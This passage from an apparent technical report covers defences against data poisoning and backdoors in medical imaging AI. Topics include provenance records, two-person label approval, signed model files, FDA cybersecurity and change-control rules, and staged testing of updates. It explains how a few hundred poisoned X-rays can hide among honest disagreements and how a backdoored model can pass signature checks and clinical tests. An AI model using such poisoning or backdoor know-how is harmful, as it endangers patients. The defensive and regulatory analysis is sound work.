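Recording where each X-ray came from makes an audit easier. If 250 X-rays in a dataset of a million are poisoned, and all of them come from one hospital that contributed 20,000, they make up 0.025% of the dataset but 1.25% of that hospital's X-rays. A reviewer who suspects the hospital can check 300 of its X-rays, chosen at random, and have a 98% chance of including at least one that is poisoned. If the dataset didn't record which hospital each X-ray came from, the reviewer would have to check about 15,000 for the same chance.

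### Separating those who label from those who approve

Abtahi considers radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators among the insiders most likely to poison data. They can submit or edit records as part of their jobs but have no access to the training code. The obvious control is to prevent any of them from adding a record to the training set on their own.

The labelling software can enforce this by blocking approval from the account that created or last changed the label. The second reader should also give a diagnosis before seeing the first reader's, since it's easy to agree with a label that is already on the screen.

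A completed approval proves that two accounts accepted the record. It offers no protection if the two people collude, if one of them has the other's password, or if the second approves everything without looking. Reviewers can also miss a hidden mark on a correctly labeled X-ray.

Deliberate errors can also hide among honest disagreements, which Abtahi puts at 3% to 5% of cases even among expert radiologists. In a million X-rays, that would be 30,000 to 50,000 disagreements, easily enough to hide 250 deliberate errors. Patterns are more informative than single cases. If nearly all of one technician's disputed labels change "pneumothorax" to "healthy", someone should investigate.

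Reading every X-ray twice would be expensive, so a manufacturer might reserve second readings for new contributors, changes to existing labels, and a random sample of the rest. The same separation should apply to doctors' ratings of AI results if the manufacturer uses them for retraining, because a false rating can harm the model as much as a false label.

### Signed model files, checked at loading

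A manufacturer can digitally sign the files of each approved version. The hospital's server should check the signature every time it loads the model, because an intruder could replace a file after installation. The server should finish this check before opening the file, because a malicious file may do damage as soon as it is loaded.

A valid signature proves that the file hasn't changed since someone with the key signed it, but it doesn't prove that the model is safe. If the technician's poisoned X-rays created a backdoor during training, the manufacturer will sign the backdoored model, and every hospital's signature check will succeed.

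Attackers can exploit the signing system itself. In early 2026, attackers compromised a component in the system that builds LiteLLM, software for connecting programs to language models, and then published a release that stole passwords and keys. Cesarano and Monperrus use the case to show that a compromised build system can give malicious software a valid signature. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by keeping the signing key on a separate machine and requiring a person to approve each signature.

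Checking signatures does not stop an intruder from replacing version 4.2 with version 4.1, which has a known weakness but a valid signature. The server should therefore also check that the file's hash matches that of the version currently approved for use.

Manufacturers can sign both the model file and a description of how they trained the model. The description gives investigators more information, but they still have to trust whoever signed it. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend reducing how much people must take on trust. An independent party can repeat the steps that always give the same output, such as preprocessing the data or compressing the finished model, and compare hashes. Only the training step then depends on the signed description.

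### A component list that includes models and data

A software component list, often called a software bill of materials, records every library in a product with its version. An AI component list adds the models and datasets. For the chest X-ray model, it might include the PyTorch version, the pretrained ResNet-50 with its hash and source, and the training snapshot. If someone later finds a backdoor in that ResNet-50, the hospital can search its lists for the hash and find out within minutes whether any of its products are affected.

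The list records only what the manufacturer says is in the product. The manufacturer may have left something out, and a listed component may be harmful. The manufacturer may also know little about the data used to train another company's language model, in which case the honest entry is "unknown". That entry is still useful because it shows the hospital what nobody has checked.

Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study which found that origin records on Hugging Face were widely incomplete and that developers rarely signed them. They also criticise existing component lists for not showing how the components are related. These relationships matter because a model made by merging two others, or by training a small model to imitate a large one, may inherit faults from the models it was made from.

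Goh and colleagues suggest dividing the work on language models among three groups. Developers or vendors document where the data and model came from, the hospital's IT security team verifies this and checks that someone has tested for backdoors, and a clinical committee oversees how medical performance is evaluated. A model that passes every check except the last should prompt an investigation, because someone may have designed it to pass the earlier ones.

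They also expect tests of multi-step clinical reasoning to expose poisoned models better than exam questions do. This is reasonable for a model that has learned many falsehoods, but they offer no experiment to support it. A backdoor triggered by one rare phrase could remain inactive throughout such a test.

### Finding every affected version

Provenance is most valuable after someone discovers the tampering. Suppose the manufacturer learns in October that the technician submitted 250 poisoned X-rays in May. The details are invented, but the search would go like this:

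1. The dataset records show every X-ray that the technician's account submitted or changed, and the snapshots that contain them.
2. The training records show that version 4.2.0 used one of those snapshots. Version 4.1.2 is older and did not.
3. Version 4.2.1 used only clean X-rays, but its training started from the weights of 4.2.0, so it is suspect too.
4. The registry shows which hospitals ran 4.2.0 or 4.2.1, and their logs show which patients' X-rays those versions read.

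Without these links, the manufacturer would have to suspect every version or guess which ones were affected. A similar problem arose on a far larger scale with LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in it. They recommended withdrawing models trained on it where possible, but nobody could list all of those models because no software connected them to the dataset.

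### Why deleting the records is not enough

Deleting the 250 X-rays from the dataset protects future versions, but doesn't change the weights of 4.2.0. Nor can the manufacturer simply subtract their effect. Training adds up a long series of small changes:

final weights = starting weights − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Each g is a gradient calculated with the weights at that step. Once a poisoned X-ray has changed the weights, every later gradient is slightly different, including those from clean X-rays. Removing the poisoned X-ray's term from the sum doesn't undo those differences.

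Copies of the model saved partway through training rarely help either, because software usually shuffles the records. With 250 poisoned X-rays among a million, the first one turns up on average after about 4,000 images, so the manufacturer would have to restart from almost the beginning.

Further training on clean X-rays may not remove the backdoor, for the same reason that the backdoor needed so few records. In the simple model, clean images have no mark, so training on them never changes v, and the backdoor stays.

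Yang and colleagues tried to repair a poisoned language model by shrinking its largest weights, because fine-tuning on poisoned data had produced larger weights. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 72% for unnecessary X-rays, and the method did less for some other tasks. Larger weights might also help detect poisoning, but the researchers compared models trained on 0%, 50% and 100% poisoned data, so a few hundred poisoned records among a million might not enlarge the weights noticeably.

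The dependable remedies are to restore a version from before the poisoning, such as 4.1.2, or to retrain without the suspect records. Restoring is faster, but the hospital loses the improvements made since that version. Retraining must start from weights that were never trained on the poisoned records, and the new version needs its own tests.

### What privacy rules and federated learning make harder

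To investigate a suspect X-ray, someone may need to find the patient's original scan and later diagnosis. Hospitals usually remove names and record numbers before sharing data, so the X-ray can no longer be traced to the patient. One solution is to give each record a random code and let the source hospital keep the only table that connects codes to patients. The manufacturer can then ask the hospital to check a record without learning whose it is.

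If a hospital has to delete a patient's data, the manufacturer can keep the hash to show which record it used, but nobody can re-examine the image or repeat the training on exactly the same data.

Some attacks would be visible only to someone who can compare patients across hospitals. In the clearest example, Abtahi's scenario with paid patients, each visit looks ordinary and only the repeated stories reveal the scheme. Abtahi reads US and European privacy law as allowing this kind of analysis, but many institutions avoid it for fear of breaking the rules. Abtahi concludes that the obstacles are mainly practical and can be overcome. A hospital would need a written purpose, limits on access, and legal advice before it started.

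With federated learning, the manufacturer never receives the training records, so it can't inspect the labels or sample the X-rays itself. Each hospital would have to keep snapshots of its own dataset and let someone audit them.

The server can limit crude attacks by taking the median of the hospitals' updates instead of the average, so that one extreme update has little influence. Abtahi recommends such methods as the main defence but warns that they are inadequate against a skilled attacker, who can keep each poisoned update within the normal range.

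The server can trace the damage later only if it has saved every hospital's update from every round. For a network the size of ResNet-50, with 50 hospitals and 100 rounds, this takes about 500 gigabytes, which is affordable. But individual updates can reveal information about patients, so some systems encrypt them and give the server access only to their total. This prevents the server from identifying which hospital sent the poisoned updates.

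Even if investigators identify the hospital, they can't subtract its contribution, because the other hospitals calculated their later updates from the poisoned model. The group has to return to the last round before that hospital's first suspect update and train again from there. The other hospitals have to take part again, and by then some may have left the project or deleted their data.

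## What regulators require for attack resistance and model changes

A manufacturer that retrains a model to remove a backdoor or resist altered images may need a regulator's permission before hospitals can use the new version. The United States has one set of rules for cybersecurity and another for changes to devices already on sale, and retraining a model against attacks does not fit neatly under either.

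### The cybersecurity duties in US law

Congress added section 524B to the federal law on food, drugs and medical devices in December 2022, and it took effect 90 days later. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, applies to any "cyber device", meaning a device that includes software the manufacturer has validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has features a cyber threat could exploit.

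FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) interprets "can connect" broadly. A device with a USB port counts, even if the manufacturer never meant it to go online. A chest X-ray model that receives images over a hospital network would almost certainly qualify.

Anyone who asks the FDA to authorise a cyber device has four duties:

- to submit a plan for finding, fixing and disclosing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale
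- to maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and to release updates and patches
- to provide a software component list
- to meet any further security requirements that the FDA sets by regulation.

Manufacturers have to release updates that fix "known unacceptable vulnerabilities" on a regular schedule that they can justify. They have to fix critical vulnerabilities that could cause "uncontrolled risks" as soon as possible, without waiting for the next scheduled update. The FDA expects the schedule to depend mainly on risk, so a surgical robot would need faster fixes than a connected thermometer, unless an intruder could use the thermometer to reach other machines.

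These duties apply to whoever submits the application. A hospital that builds a model for its own patients and never submits an application has no duties under this section, although it faces the same attacks.

The statute doesn't mention adversarial examples or data poisoning, and it sets no perturbation size or minimum robust accuracy. The fourth duty would allow the FDA to set such a figure by regulation.

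### What the guidance adds

The FDA's guidance describes the evidence the agency would normally accept. The agency issued the current edition on 3 February 2026, replacing one from June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), this was a "Level 2" revision, a category for minor changes and technical clarifications. It aligned the guidance with a new regulation on manufacturers' quality management that had taken effect the day before.

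That regulation is binding, but the guidance is not, so a manufacturer can use another method that satisfies the law. Ignoring the guidance is still risky. In one FDA example, alarm software for a nurses' station lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. The agency could ask for more evidence and would probably refuse to clear the product if that evidence was inadequate. It could in principle treat an image model that fails under tiny alterations the same way, but the example is about encryption, and a manufacturer can't infer from it how much resistance an image model would need.

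Much of the technical advice covers measures described earlier in this report, such as signing software updates and checking files before they run. The FDA also notes that cryptographic checks can show that nobody has changed the data, but "do not verify data validity". An X-ray altered before the scanner signs it will therefore still pass the check.

AAMI, a US standards organisation for medical technology, addresses machine-learning threats more directly in CR515:2025. The FDA had recognised the document by March 2026, so manufacturers can cite it in submissions, but its use is voluntary.

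| Text | Is it binding? | Does it require a particular robust accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Yes, for anyone submitting a cyber device | No |
| Cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | No | It could only recommend one |
| AAMI CR515:2025 | No | It could only recommend one |
| Guidance on change control plans, August 2025 | No | It could only recommend one |
| A manufacturer's own authorised plan | Yes, for that device | Only if the plan includes one |

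The last row matters most for retrained models, because a manufacturer can turn its own robustness target into a condition for releasing an update.

### Authorising changes in advance

A manufacturer must generally make a new submission to the FDA before changing a device's intended use or making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining a diagnostic model can easily have such an effect. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA review a planned change together with the device, so the manufacturer can make that change later without another submission.

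The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It covers the contents of a plan, the FDA's review and the changes that still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). A plan has the same three parts as in the previous edition (2024), which is the source of the details and examples below.

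**Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change and the performance it expects afterwards. It also states how often it will update the device, whether the updates will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so "improve the model" would be too vague.

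The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The developers must not have access to the test data, and the manufacturer must set the pass mark in advance. If a new version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and leave the old version in place.

The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one, to prevent a slow decline. If the manufacturer compared each update only with the previous version and allowed a loss of one percentage point in sensitivity each time, sensitivity could fall five points over five updates without any update failing a test.

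In the **impact assessment**, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For example, a plan might allow both retraining and new types of scanner. Each could be harmless alone, but the retrained model might do badly on images from the new scanners.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves urgent images up the reading queue. Its change plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to find more misplaced tubes, and to add compatible X-ray machines. The manufacturer does both, passes the tests in the protocol and updates the labelling, so it needs no new submission.

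The manufacturer then uses the same images to train the model to find pneumothorax as well. The plan didn't include this function, so the manufacturer needs a new submission even though the function is as sensitive and specific as the old one.

A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The company needs a new submission even though the plan included the retraining.

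The guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan has legal force. Departing from the plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA could seize the product or seek a court order.

### Which version does the plan control?

Al-Faruque (2024) reported in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* that the 2024 edition added a section on version control. Much of that section concerns versions of the plan itself. Each plan has a title and version number, and the letter authorising the device names both. A hospital can ask to see the letter to find out whether a product has a plan and which version applies.

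The FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users about changes that affect how they use the device, for instance through a version history. It also asks manufacturers to consider how version information will appear when a doctor looks at a result. If a device must carry a unique device identifier, a new version or model needs a new identifier. None of this requires a version hash in every result, so a manufacturer could follow the advice and still leave an investigator with only a version number such as "4.1".

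Plans can also allow hospitals to run different versions, for example to suit local patients. This may improve accuracy, but it makes security harder to manage. In its cybersecurity guidance, the FDA advises manufacturers to assess each vulnerability separately for every version still in use. A company with 50 local versions of a model would need 50 robustness tests, because an attack that fails on one set of weights may work on another.

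Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already authorised. If a manufacturer wants to replace a device that has a plan, it must compare the new product with the version of the old device from before any changes under that plan. A later version can be used only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission. The manufacturer therefore has to keep the original version in working order, perhaps years after the last hospital stopped using it.

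### Is retraining against attacks a security fix?

Suppose a manufacturer discovers that changing a chest X-ray by one grey level can cause its model to miss a pneumothorax, and uses adversarial training to produce a more resistant version with the same network design. The manufacturer should release the new version promptly if it is a security fix, but may have to wait for FDA review if it is a change to clinical performance.

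A model change made to stop an attack is arguably a security fix, and section 524B requires manufacturers to patch vulnerabilities. The FDA also uses "threat" broadly and notes that something can put a device at risk without being an attack.

It is unclear whether a new set of weights counts as a patch. FDA guidance describes a patch as an action that "modifies device code to address a cyber risk". Weights are numbers that the code uses, so on a narrow reading they aren't code. But the same guidance cites a definition of software that includes stored data as well as programs, which would cover weights.

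It is also unclear whether the model's weakness is the kind of vulnerability the law is meant to cover. Almost every undefended image network has the same weakness. If the FDA treated it as a critical vulnerability, most manufacturers of imaging AI would have to issue urgent updates, and there is no sign that the agency expects this.

For devices cleared through the 510(k) route, the cybersecurity guidance refers manufacturers to the FDA's 2017 guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device*. Under the first question in that document, a new submission is probably unnecessary if the manufacturer made the change solely to strengthen cybersecurity and it has no other effect on the device.

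Adversarial training fails this test because a manufacturer can't claim that it has no other effect. It can change every weight, and the networks that Rodriguez and colleagues trained this way lost 3 to 12 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered X-rays. The comparison below applies the same reasoning to other defences.

| Change | Effect on ordinary diagnoses | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
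| Patching a library, with identical scores on test images | None found | Security fix |
| Limiting how many images one account can submit | None on the model, but possible delays | Security fix, if tests show no harmful delay |
| Replacing the encryption method | None on the model | Security change that may itself need a submission |
| Adding a filter that cleans each image | May remove faint signs of disease | Clinical change |
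| Adversarial training | May lower accuracy | Clinical change with a security purpose |

So the manufacturer should treat robustness retraining as a change to clinical performance unless the FDA says otherwise. That determines how to test the new version, but the security review is still incomplete.

The FDA's cybersecurity guidance lists changes that are unlikely to affect cybersecurity, including "a change to an algorithm without change to architecture/software structure/connectivity". Retraining the same network fits this description almost exactly. For such changes, the agency asks for less security documentation, mainly an update on existing plans, an account of any critical vulnerabilities and a component list.

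This makes sense for ordinary software security, because new weights don't open a network port or weaken a password, but it makes little sense for adversarial examples. A manufacturer could send the FDA an update meant to make the model more resistant to attack, with almost no evidence that it does. Worse, a manufacturer could retrain a resistant model in the ordinary way, accidentally remove its protection, and describe the update as unlikely to affect security.

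The list gives examples of what is true "in general", not strict rules, and the FDA intends to consider known security concerns whatever the type of change. But the agency doesn't say whether vulnerability to altered images is one of those concerns. It could remove much of the doubt by stating that retraining can affect resistance to attack.

### Putting robustness in the plan

A manufacturer can avoid some of this uncertainty by including the retraining in its PCCP. An entry might look like the one below, which uses invented figures.

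| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the same network on X-rays altered by up to one grey level per pixel, with no change to its inputs or intended use |
| Protocol: data and retraining | Use new images from at least ten hospitals, and keep the test images from the developers |
| Protocol: performance | Keep sensitivity and specificity within 2 points of the original, and reach 60% robust accuracy under a named attack |
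| Protocol: update | Sign the new files, notify hospitals and keep the previous version available |
| Impact assessment | Compare the harm from successful attacks with the harm from missing more faint pneumothoraces |

The FDA's example plan for patient-monitoring software offers some precedent for accepting a small loss in one measure to gain in another. It allows retraining to reduce false alarms as long as sensitivity stays within an agreed margin of the original. A robustness plan could use the same structure, although the FDA would still have to judge whether the gain justified the loss.

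The margin may be difficult to meet. None of the four networks that Rodriguez and colleagues retrained would have stayed within a 2-point limit on lost accuracy for X-rays. A looser limit would be easier to meet but harder to justify, because the lost accuracy affects every patient, while few, if any, will ever have an altered scan.

A test that names the attack can also become outdated, because the manufacturer has to specify it in advance and researchers keep finding stronger attacks. Changing an authorised plan will generally require a new submission, so the manufacturer could be left testing each update against an attack that experts no longer take seriously. It might propose the named attack as a minimum and commit to adding stronger ones, if the FDA accepts a test that can only become harder.

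In its suggested questions for the protocol, the FDA addresses poisoning more directly than altered inputs. It asks what would stop someone from maliciously adding or deleting records to affect the model's performance. Where it mentions algorithm robustness, it refers to changing clinical inputs and conditions, which is closer to drift than to attack.

### Conflicting advice on older versions

Hospitals need to be able to restore an earlier model if an update goes wrong, and the FDA asks manufacturers whether their plans include criteria for doing this. But in its cybersecurity guidance, the FDA tells manufacturers not to allow rollbacks "unless absolutely necessary for safety reasons", because attackers could use them to bring back a known weakness.

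Both pieces of advice are sound. If version 4.2 starts missing pneumothoraces, the hospital should go back to 4.1.2, but an intruder who has stolen an administrator's password should not be able to do the same. The FDA suggests that the manufacturer could sign a special authorisation for each exceptional downgrade, and asks for a record of the event. An old file with a valid signature would then not be enough to downgrade the model.

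If the manufacturer has to sign every rollback, a hospital that discovers a fault overnight can't restore an earlier version until the company responds. The hospital therefore also needs a way to switch the model off without the manufacturer's permission.

### Generative models and the unfinished guidance

The FDA's most relevant document on AI devices, published in January 2025, is still a draft. It covers marketing submissions and the management of AI devices throughout their use. Its cybersecurity section lists data poisoning and model evasion (attacks with adversarial examples) among the threats to consider. A final version could clarify how much evidence manufacturers need on each.

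Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that finishing this document was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. One of the seven documents prioritized for completion was left over from the previous year, so being on the list doesn't guarantee that the FDA will finish a document on time.

The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI. For now it has only the discussion paper of August 2026, in which the FDA asks for views on assessing risk, evaluating devices before sale and monitoring them afterwards, to help it decide on an approach. Manufacturers can't rely on the paper as a statement of what the FDA will accept.

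Version control is hardest when a device depends on another company's foundation model (a large general-purpose model) and that company changes it. The existing rules on change control plans fit this situation badly. They call for the device maker to specify changes, test them before release and hold them back if they fail. The device maker can do none of this if the supplier replaces the model without warning under the same name.

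A plan could work if the supplier offered dated releases and kept the old one available during testing. The device maker could list "move to a newer release of the same model" as a planned change and run a fixed set of clinical and prompt-injection tests. Even then, the FDA would have to accept a planned change to a model that did not exist when it reviewed the plan. The effects of such a change are much harder to predict than those of retraining a chest X-ray network on more images.

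### Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union

The US, Canadian and British regulators agreed on five principles in FDA, Health Canada and MHRA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023). Plans should:

- cover specific changes within the device's original purpose
- take account of risk, including the combined risk of several changes
- rest on evidence from before and after each change
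- keep users informed
- cover the device's whole life.

The principles don't create a shared approval, and each country can run its plans differently. A manufacturer with an authorised US plan can't assume it may release the same update in Britain or Canada. The FDA, Health Canada and MHRA also call for plans to include ways to detect and roll back a change that fails its performance criteria.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is more explicit about attacks than section 524B. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This includes, "where appropriate", measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components and adversarial examples. Like section 524B, it sets no minimum accuracy under attack.

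Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets EU rules, after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, it exempts changes that the provider planned in advance and described in the technical documentation at the first assessment. This exemption resembles a PCCP. The Act's definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes planned at that stage. EU lawmakers have since revised the timetable for high-risk systems, so the 2024 text isn't a reliable guide to which requirements already apply to manufacturers.

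The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also covers AI devices. Many of them need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. A manufacturer with a certificate for its technical documentation needs the notified body's approval for changes that could affect the device's safety or performance. Adversarial training could affect performance for the same reason as in the United States, so the manufacturer would have to consider whether it needs approval even if it calls the change a security update.

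### Stricter tests or faster updates?

One argument for stricter testing is that manufacturers can now choose a weak attack, test one version and report a high robust accuracy. Even published studies have used attack settings that made their defences look better than they were. Another argument is that, under change control plans, the FDA doesn't review each later version before hospitals receive it. In 2026, the agency refused to exempt radiology software from review, partly because of poor performance testing, and manufacturers may not test robustness any more carefully if nobody asks for the results.

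The FDA, Health Canada and MHRA acknowledge that requirements such as additional review don't always keep up with how quickly developers improve their models. While a manufacturer waits for permission to fix a known weakness, hospitals continue to use the vulnerable version. A fixed robustness standard might also encourage manufacturers to defend against small pixel changes but neglect hidden instructions, poisoned data or X-rays rebuilt by an image generator.

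A minimum score could even harm patients. Suppose adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images by c percentage points and raises it on altered images by g. It reduces the total number of errors only if the share of altered images is greater than:

c / (c + g)

For the smallest ResNet in the X-ray experiments, c was about 3 and g was at least 60. The training would therefore reduce errors only if more than about 5% of images were altered, or slightly fewer if g was larger. At a hospital with 10 altered studies among 100,000, it would cause far more errors than it prevented. An insurer that receives 100 altered photographs among 1,000 might benefit from the same kind of training. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they aren't, but these two cases differ too much for that to matter much.

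This is a strong reason not to set one minimum score for every diagnostic model. Testing is still useful, because a regulator can't judge the trade-off without knowing both c and g. The FDA could require manufacturers to report robust accuracy for each new version, along with the perturbation size, the attack settings and the accuracy on unaltered images. The tests would take computing time and some expertise, but need not involve another round of review.

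If manufacturers object that publishing the results would show attackers which products to target, they could give the exact attack settings to the FDA and hospitals in confidence, and publish only whether the new version is more or less resistant than the one it replaces.

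## Testing an update before it replaces the current version

When a manufacturer retrains its chest X-ray model, the result is a candidate, a version that nobody yet uses on patients. The current version keeps running, so there is usually time to test the candidate in stages.

| Stage | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Whether the candidate diagnoses known cases well |
| Comparison with the current version and a fixed reference | Whether it is worse than what hospitals have now, or than what they started with |
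| Subgroup results | Whether some patients lose while the average improves |
| Silent mode | Whether it works on today's patients, scanners and connections |
| Limited release | How doctors respond to its results |
| Full release | Rare errors, and problems at hospitals unlike the first ones |

A fixed test set is a collection of labelled cases that developers never use to train or adjust the model. They test every version on the same cases, so a better score can't come from an easier batch of patients. They have to split the data by patient, because a model trained on someone's March X-ray may score unusually well on the same person's April X-ray. Comparing file hashes would catch exact copies but not a second X-ray of the same person.

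The fixed reference is usually the test result of the first approved version, and it guards against a slow decline over several updates.

### Cases that the update gets newly wrong

Suppose the old version is right on 900 of 1,000 test cases and the new one on 920. The update looks like a clear improvement, but the totals don't show which cases changed:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
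|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 870 | 30 |
| **Old version wrong** | 50 | 50 |

The update corrects 50 errors and introduces 30. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, call the newly wrong cases negative flips and measure them as a share of all test cases:

NF = (number of cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / (number of test cases)

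Here NF is 30/1,000, or 3%. The same gain in accuracy could come with anywhere from 0 to 80 newly wrong cases, so accuracy alone doesn't show how many there are.

The 30 new errors may also matter more than the 50 corrected ones. If the corrected errors were false alarms on healthy patients and the new ones are missed pneumothoraces, the update could do more harm than good. Doctors may have learned which kinds of cases they can rely on the old version for, and they have no reason to become more careful with those cases after an update. Someone should look at all 30 cases before release, which would probably take a day at most.

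Subgroup results can show whether the new errors have something in common. Suppose 100 of the X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to move. If the update misreads 18 of these that the current version read correctly, and corrects only 3, accuracy on portable X-rays could fall from 85% to 70%, while accuracy on the other 900 rises from 90.6% to 94.4%.

Small groups also produce false alarms. If a tester checks 20 groups and each has a 5% chance of looking worse by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Naming the most important groups in advance helps, as does collecting more cases when an unexpected group looks worse.

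Developers can try to prevent negative flips during training. Angioni and colleagues describe a method by Yan and colleagues that adds a penalty when the new version's outputs differ from the old one's, with extra weight on cases the old version got right.

### Silent mode

In silent mode, a model runs on live cases without showing its results to clinicians. To test an update this way, clinicians keep using the current version while the new version analyzes the same X-rays and sends its results only to a log. Kadoury and colleagues require silent mode on PACS-AI before clinicians see any model's results.

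In 2022, *The silent trial* showed that testing a model on stored images can miss serious problems. The model predicted whether a blockage was causing swollen kidneys in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 in earlier testing but only 0.50, no better than guessing, in silent mode, when its predictions did not affect any infant's care. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected these problems, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of silent cases.

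A scoping review of silent trials, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, found large differences in how researchers run them. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), researchers used measures with little clinical value in some trials, and in others they gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. No formal guidelines exist for these trials. A manufacturer's claim that its update "passed a silent trial" therefore means little unless the manufacturer also reports the cases, measures and pass mark.

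Besides measuring accuracy, a silent trial can include choosing risk thresholds, checking that the software fits into the hospital's workflow, and assessing fairness among local patients, according to *Artificial intelligence in context*, a commentary introducing an international project on such trials.

Testing an update in silent mode takes less review than testing a new product, because staff only need to review cases where the two versions disagree. An X-ray that both versions label the same way can't affect which is more accurate. In the invented example, the versions disagree on 80 cases in 1,000, so a hospital with 300 chest X-rays a day would have about 24 disagreements to settle. Someone who has seen neither answer should settle them, because the original radiologist may already have seen the current version's answer, which could bias the comparison in that version's favour.

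A month of silent mode is still too short to measure small changes. If 1% of those X-rays show a pneumothorax, the hospital will see about 90 cases in 30 days, and a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The hospital could detect a failure like the kidney model's, but not a two-point drop in sensitivity.

### Limited release, then full release

Silent mode can't show what happens when doctors act on the results. *AI as an intervention* similarly distinguishes silent trials, which measure how a model behaves, from the prospective trials needed to find out whether the model improves patients' outcomes.

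*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of clinical AI after development. One reported a probable case of automation bias, in which a person accepts a wrong answer because the software gave it. In another, AI help improved doctors' average performance on brain MRI scans but led them to change some correct decisions to wrong ones.

In a limited release, the hospital might switch on the update in one department while the others keep the current version. One study in the review, by Thomas and colleagues, shows what staff can check during a staged introduction. Consultants gave the images a second reading, and staff tracked patients who came back, investigated the causes of errors and compared software versions.

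A limited release exposes fewer patients to a bad update, but it can miss rare errors. If the update makes a serious new mistake once in every 1,000 X-rays, a release covering 500 has a 39% chance of including one. It takes about 3,000 X-rays to raise the chance to 95%. Some errors will appear only after full release, when the update is used on far more patients and with more types of scanner.

El Arab and colleagues found little direct evidence from live use, most of it from wealthy countries and much of it from radiology. They don't identify a best sequence of tests. The main reason to release an update in stages is that each stage can reveal different things, so hospitals can reasonably shorten the process for small changes. Retrained weights need a month in silent mode, which is hardly necessary for a library patch that leaves every score identical.

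### AEGIS, a set of release rules

Testing only protects patients if someone has decided in advance which results should stop a release. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, turn this decision into rules that software can apply. They designed AEGIS to put predetermined change control plans into practice. It uses three datasets:

- The training dataset grows with each round and produces the next candidate.
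- The Golden dataset is a fixed test set that never enters training.
- The Drifting dataset is the newest batch of cases. It shows whether incoming data have changed, and then joins the training data.

AEGIS checks its rules in the order below and applies the first one that fits the candidate. The limits shown are those used in its sepsis test. The drift score is the share of 34 monitored measurements, such as heart rate, whose distribution has changed significantly.

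| Decision | Rule in the sepsis test | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 0.65 | Nobody releases the candidate |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below the fixed reference | People examine the candidate first |
| Conditional approval | Drift score from 0.30 to 0.70, or a concern about fairness or explainability | Release with closer monitoring |
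| Approve | None of the above | Release |

A separate alarm goes off if the current version's sensitivity on the newest batch is below 0.65 or too far below that version's Golden result, or if the drift score is above 0.90.

Keeping the alarm separate allows combinations that a single scale couldn't express. "Approve" with an alarm means the candidate is acceptable and the current version may be failing, which is a reason to release the update sooner. "Reject" with an alarm is the worst result, because the current version may be unsafe and there is no acceptable replacement.

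### Eleven rounds of sepsis prediction

Afdideh and colleagues tested the rules on records of 20,336 intensive-care patients from one hospital, keeping 4,067 as the Golden dataset. The model predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. They retrained it in each round and designed the last five rounds to produce particular decisions.

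| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Drift score | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First 8,134 patients | 0.723 | 0 | Approve | No |
| 1–5 | Ordinary batches | 0.742–0.753 | 0 | Approve | No |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.412 | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | 3,000 ordinary records | 0.702 | 0 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 severely distorted records | 0.697 | 1.000 | Approve | Yes |
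| 9 | 3,000 ordinary records | 0.824 | 0.029 | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 records with false labels and heavy noise | 0.428 | 1.000 | Reject | Yes |

This was a simulation. Afdideh and colleagues describe the thresholds as illustrative and say that the models are not for clinical use. The simulation shows that the rules can produce all four decisions, but it does not show that these thresholds would protect patients.

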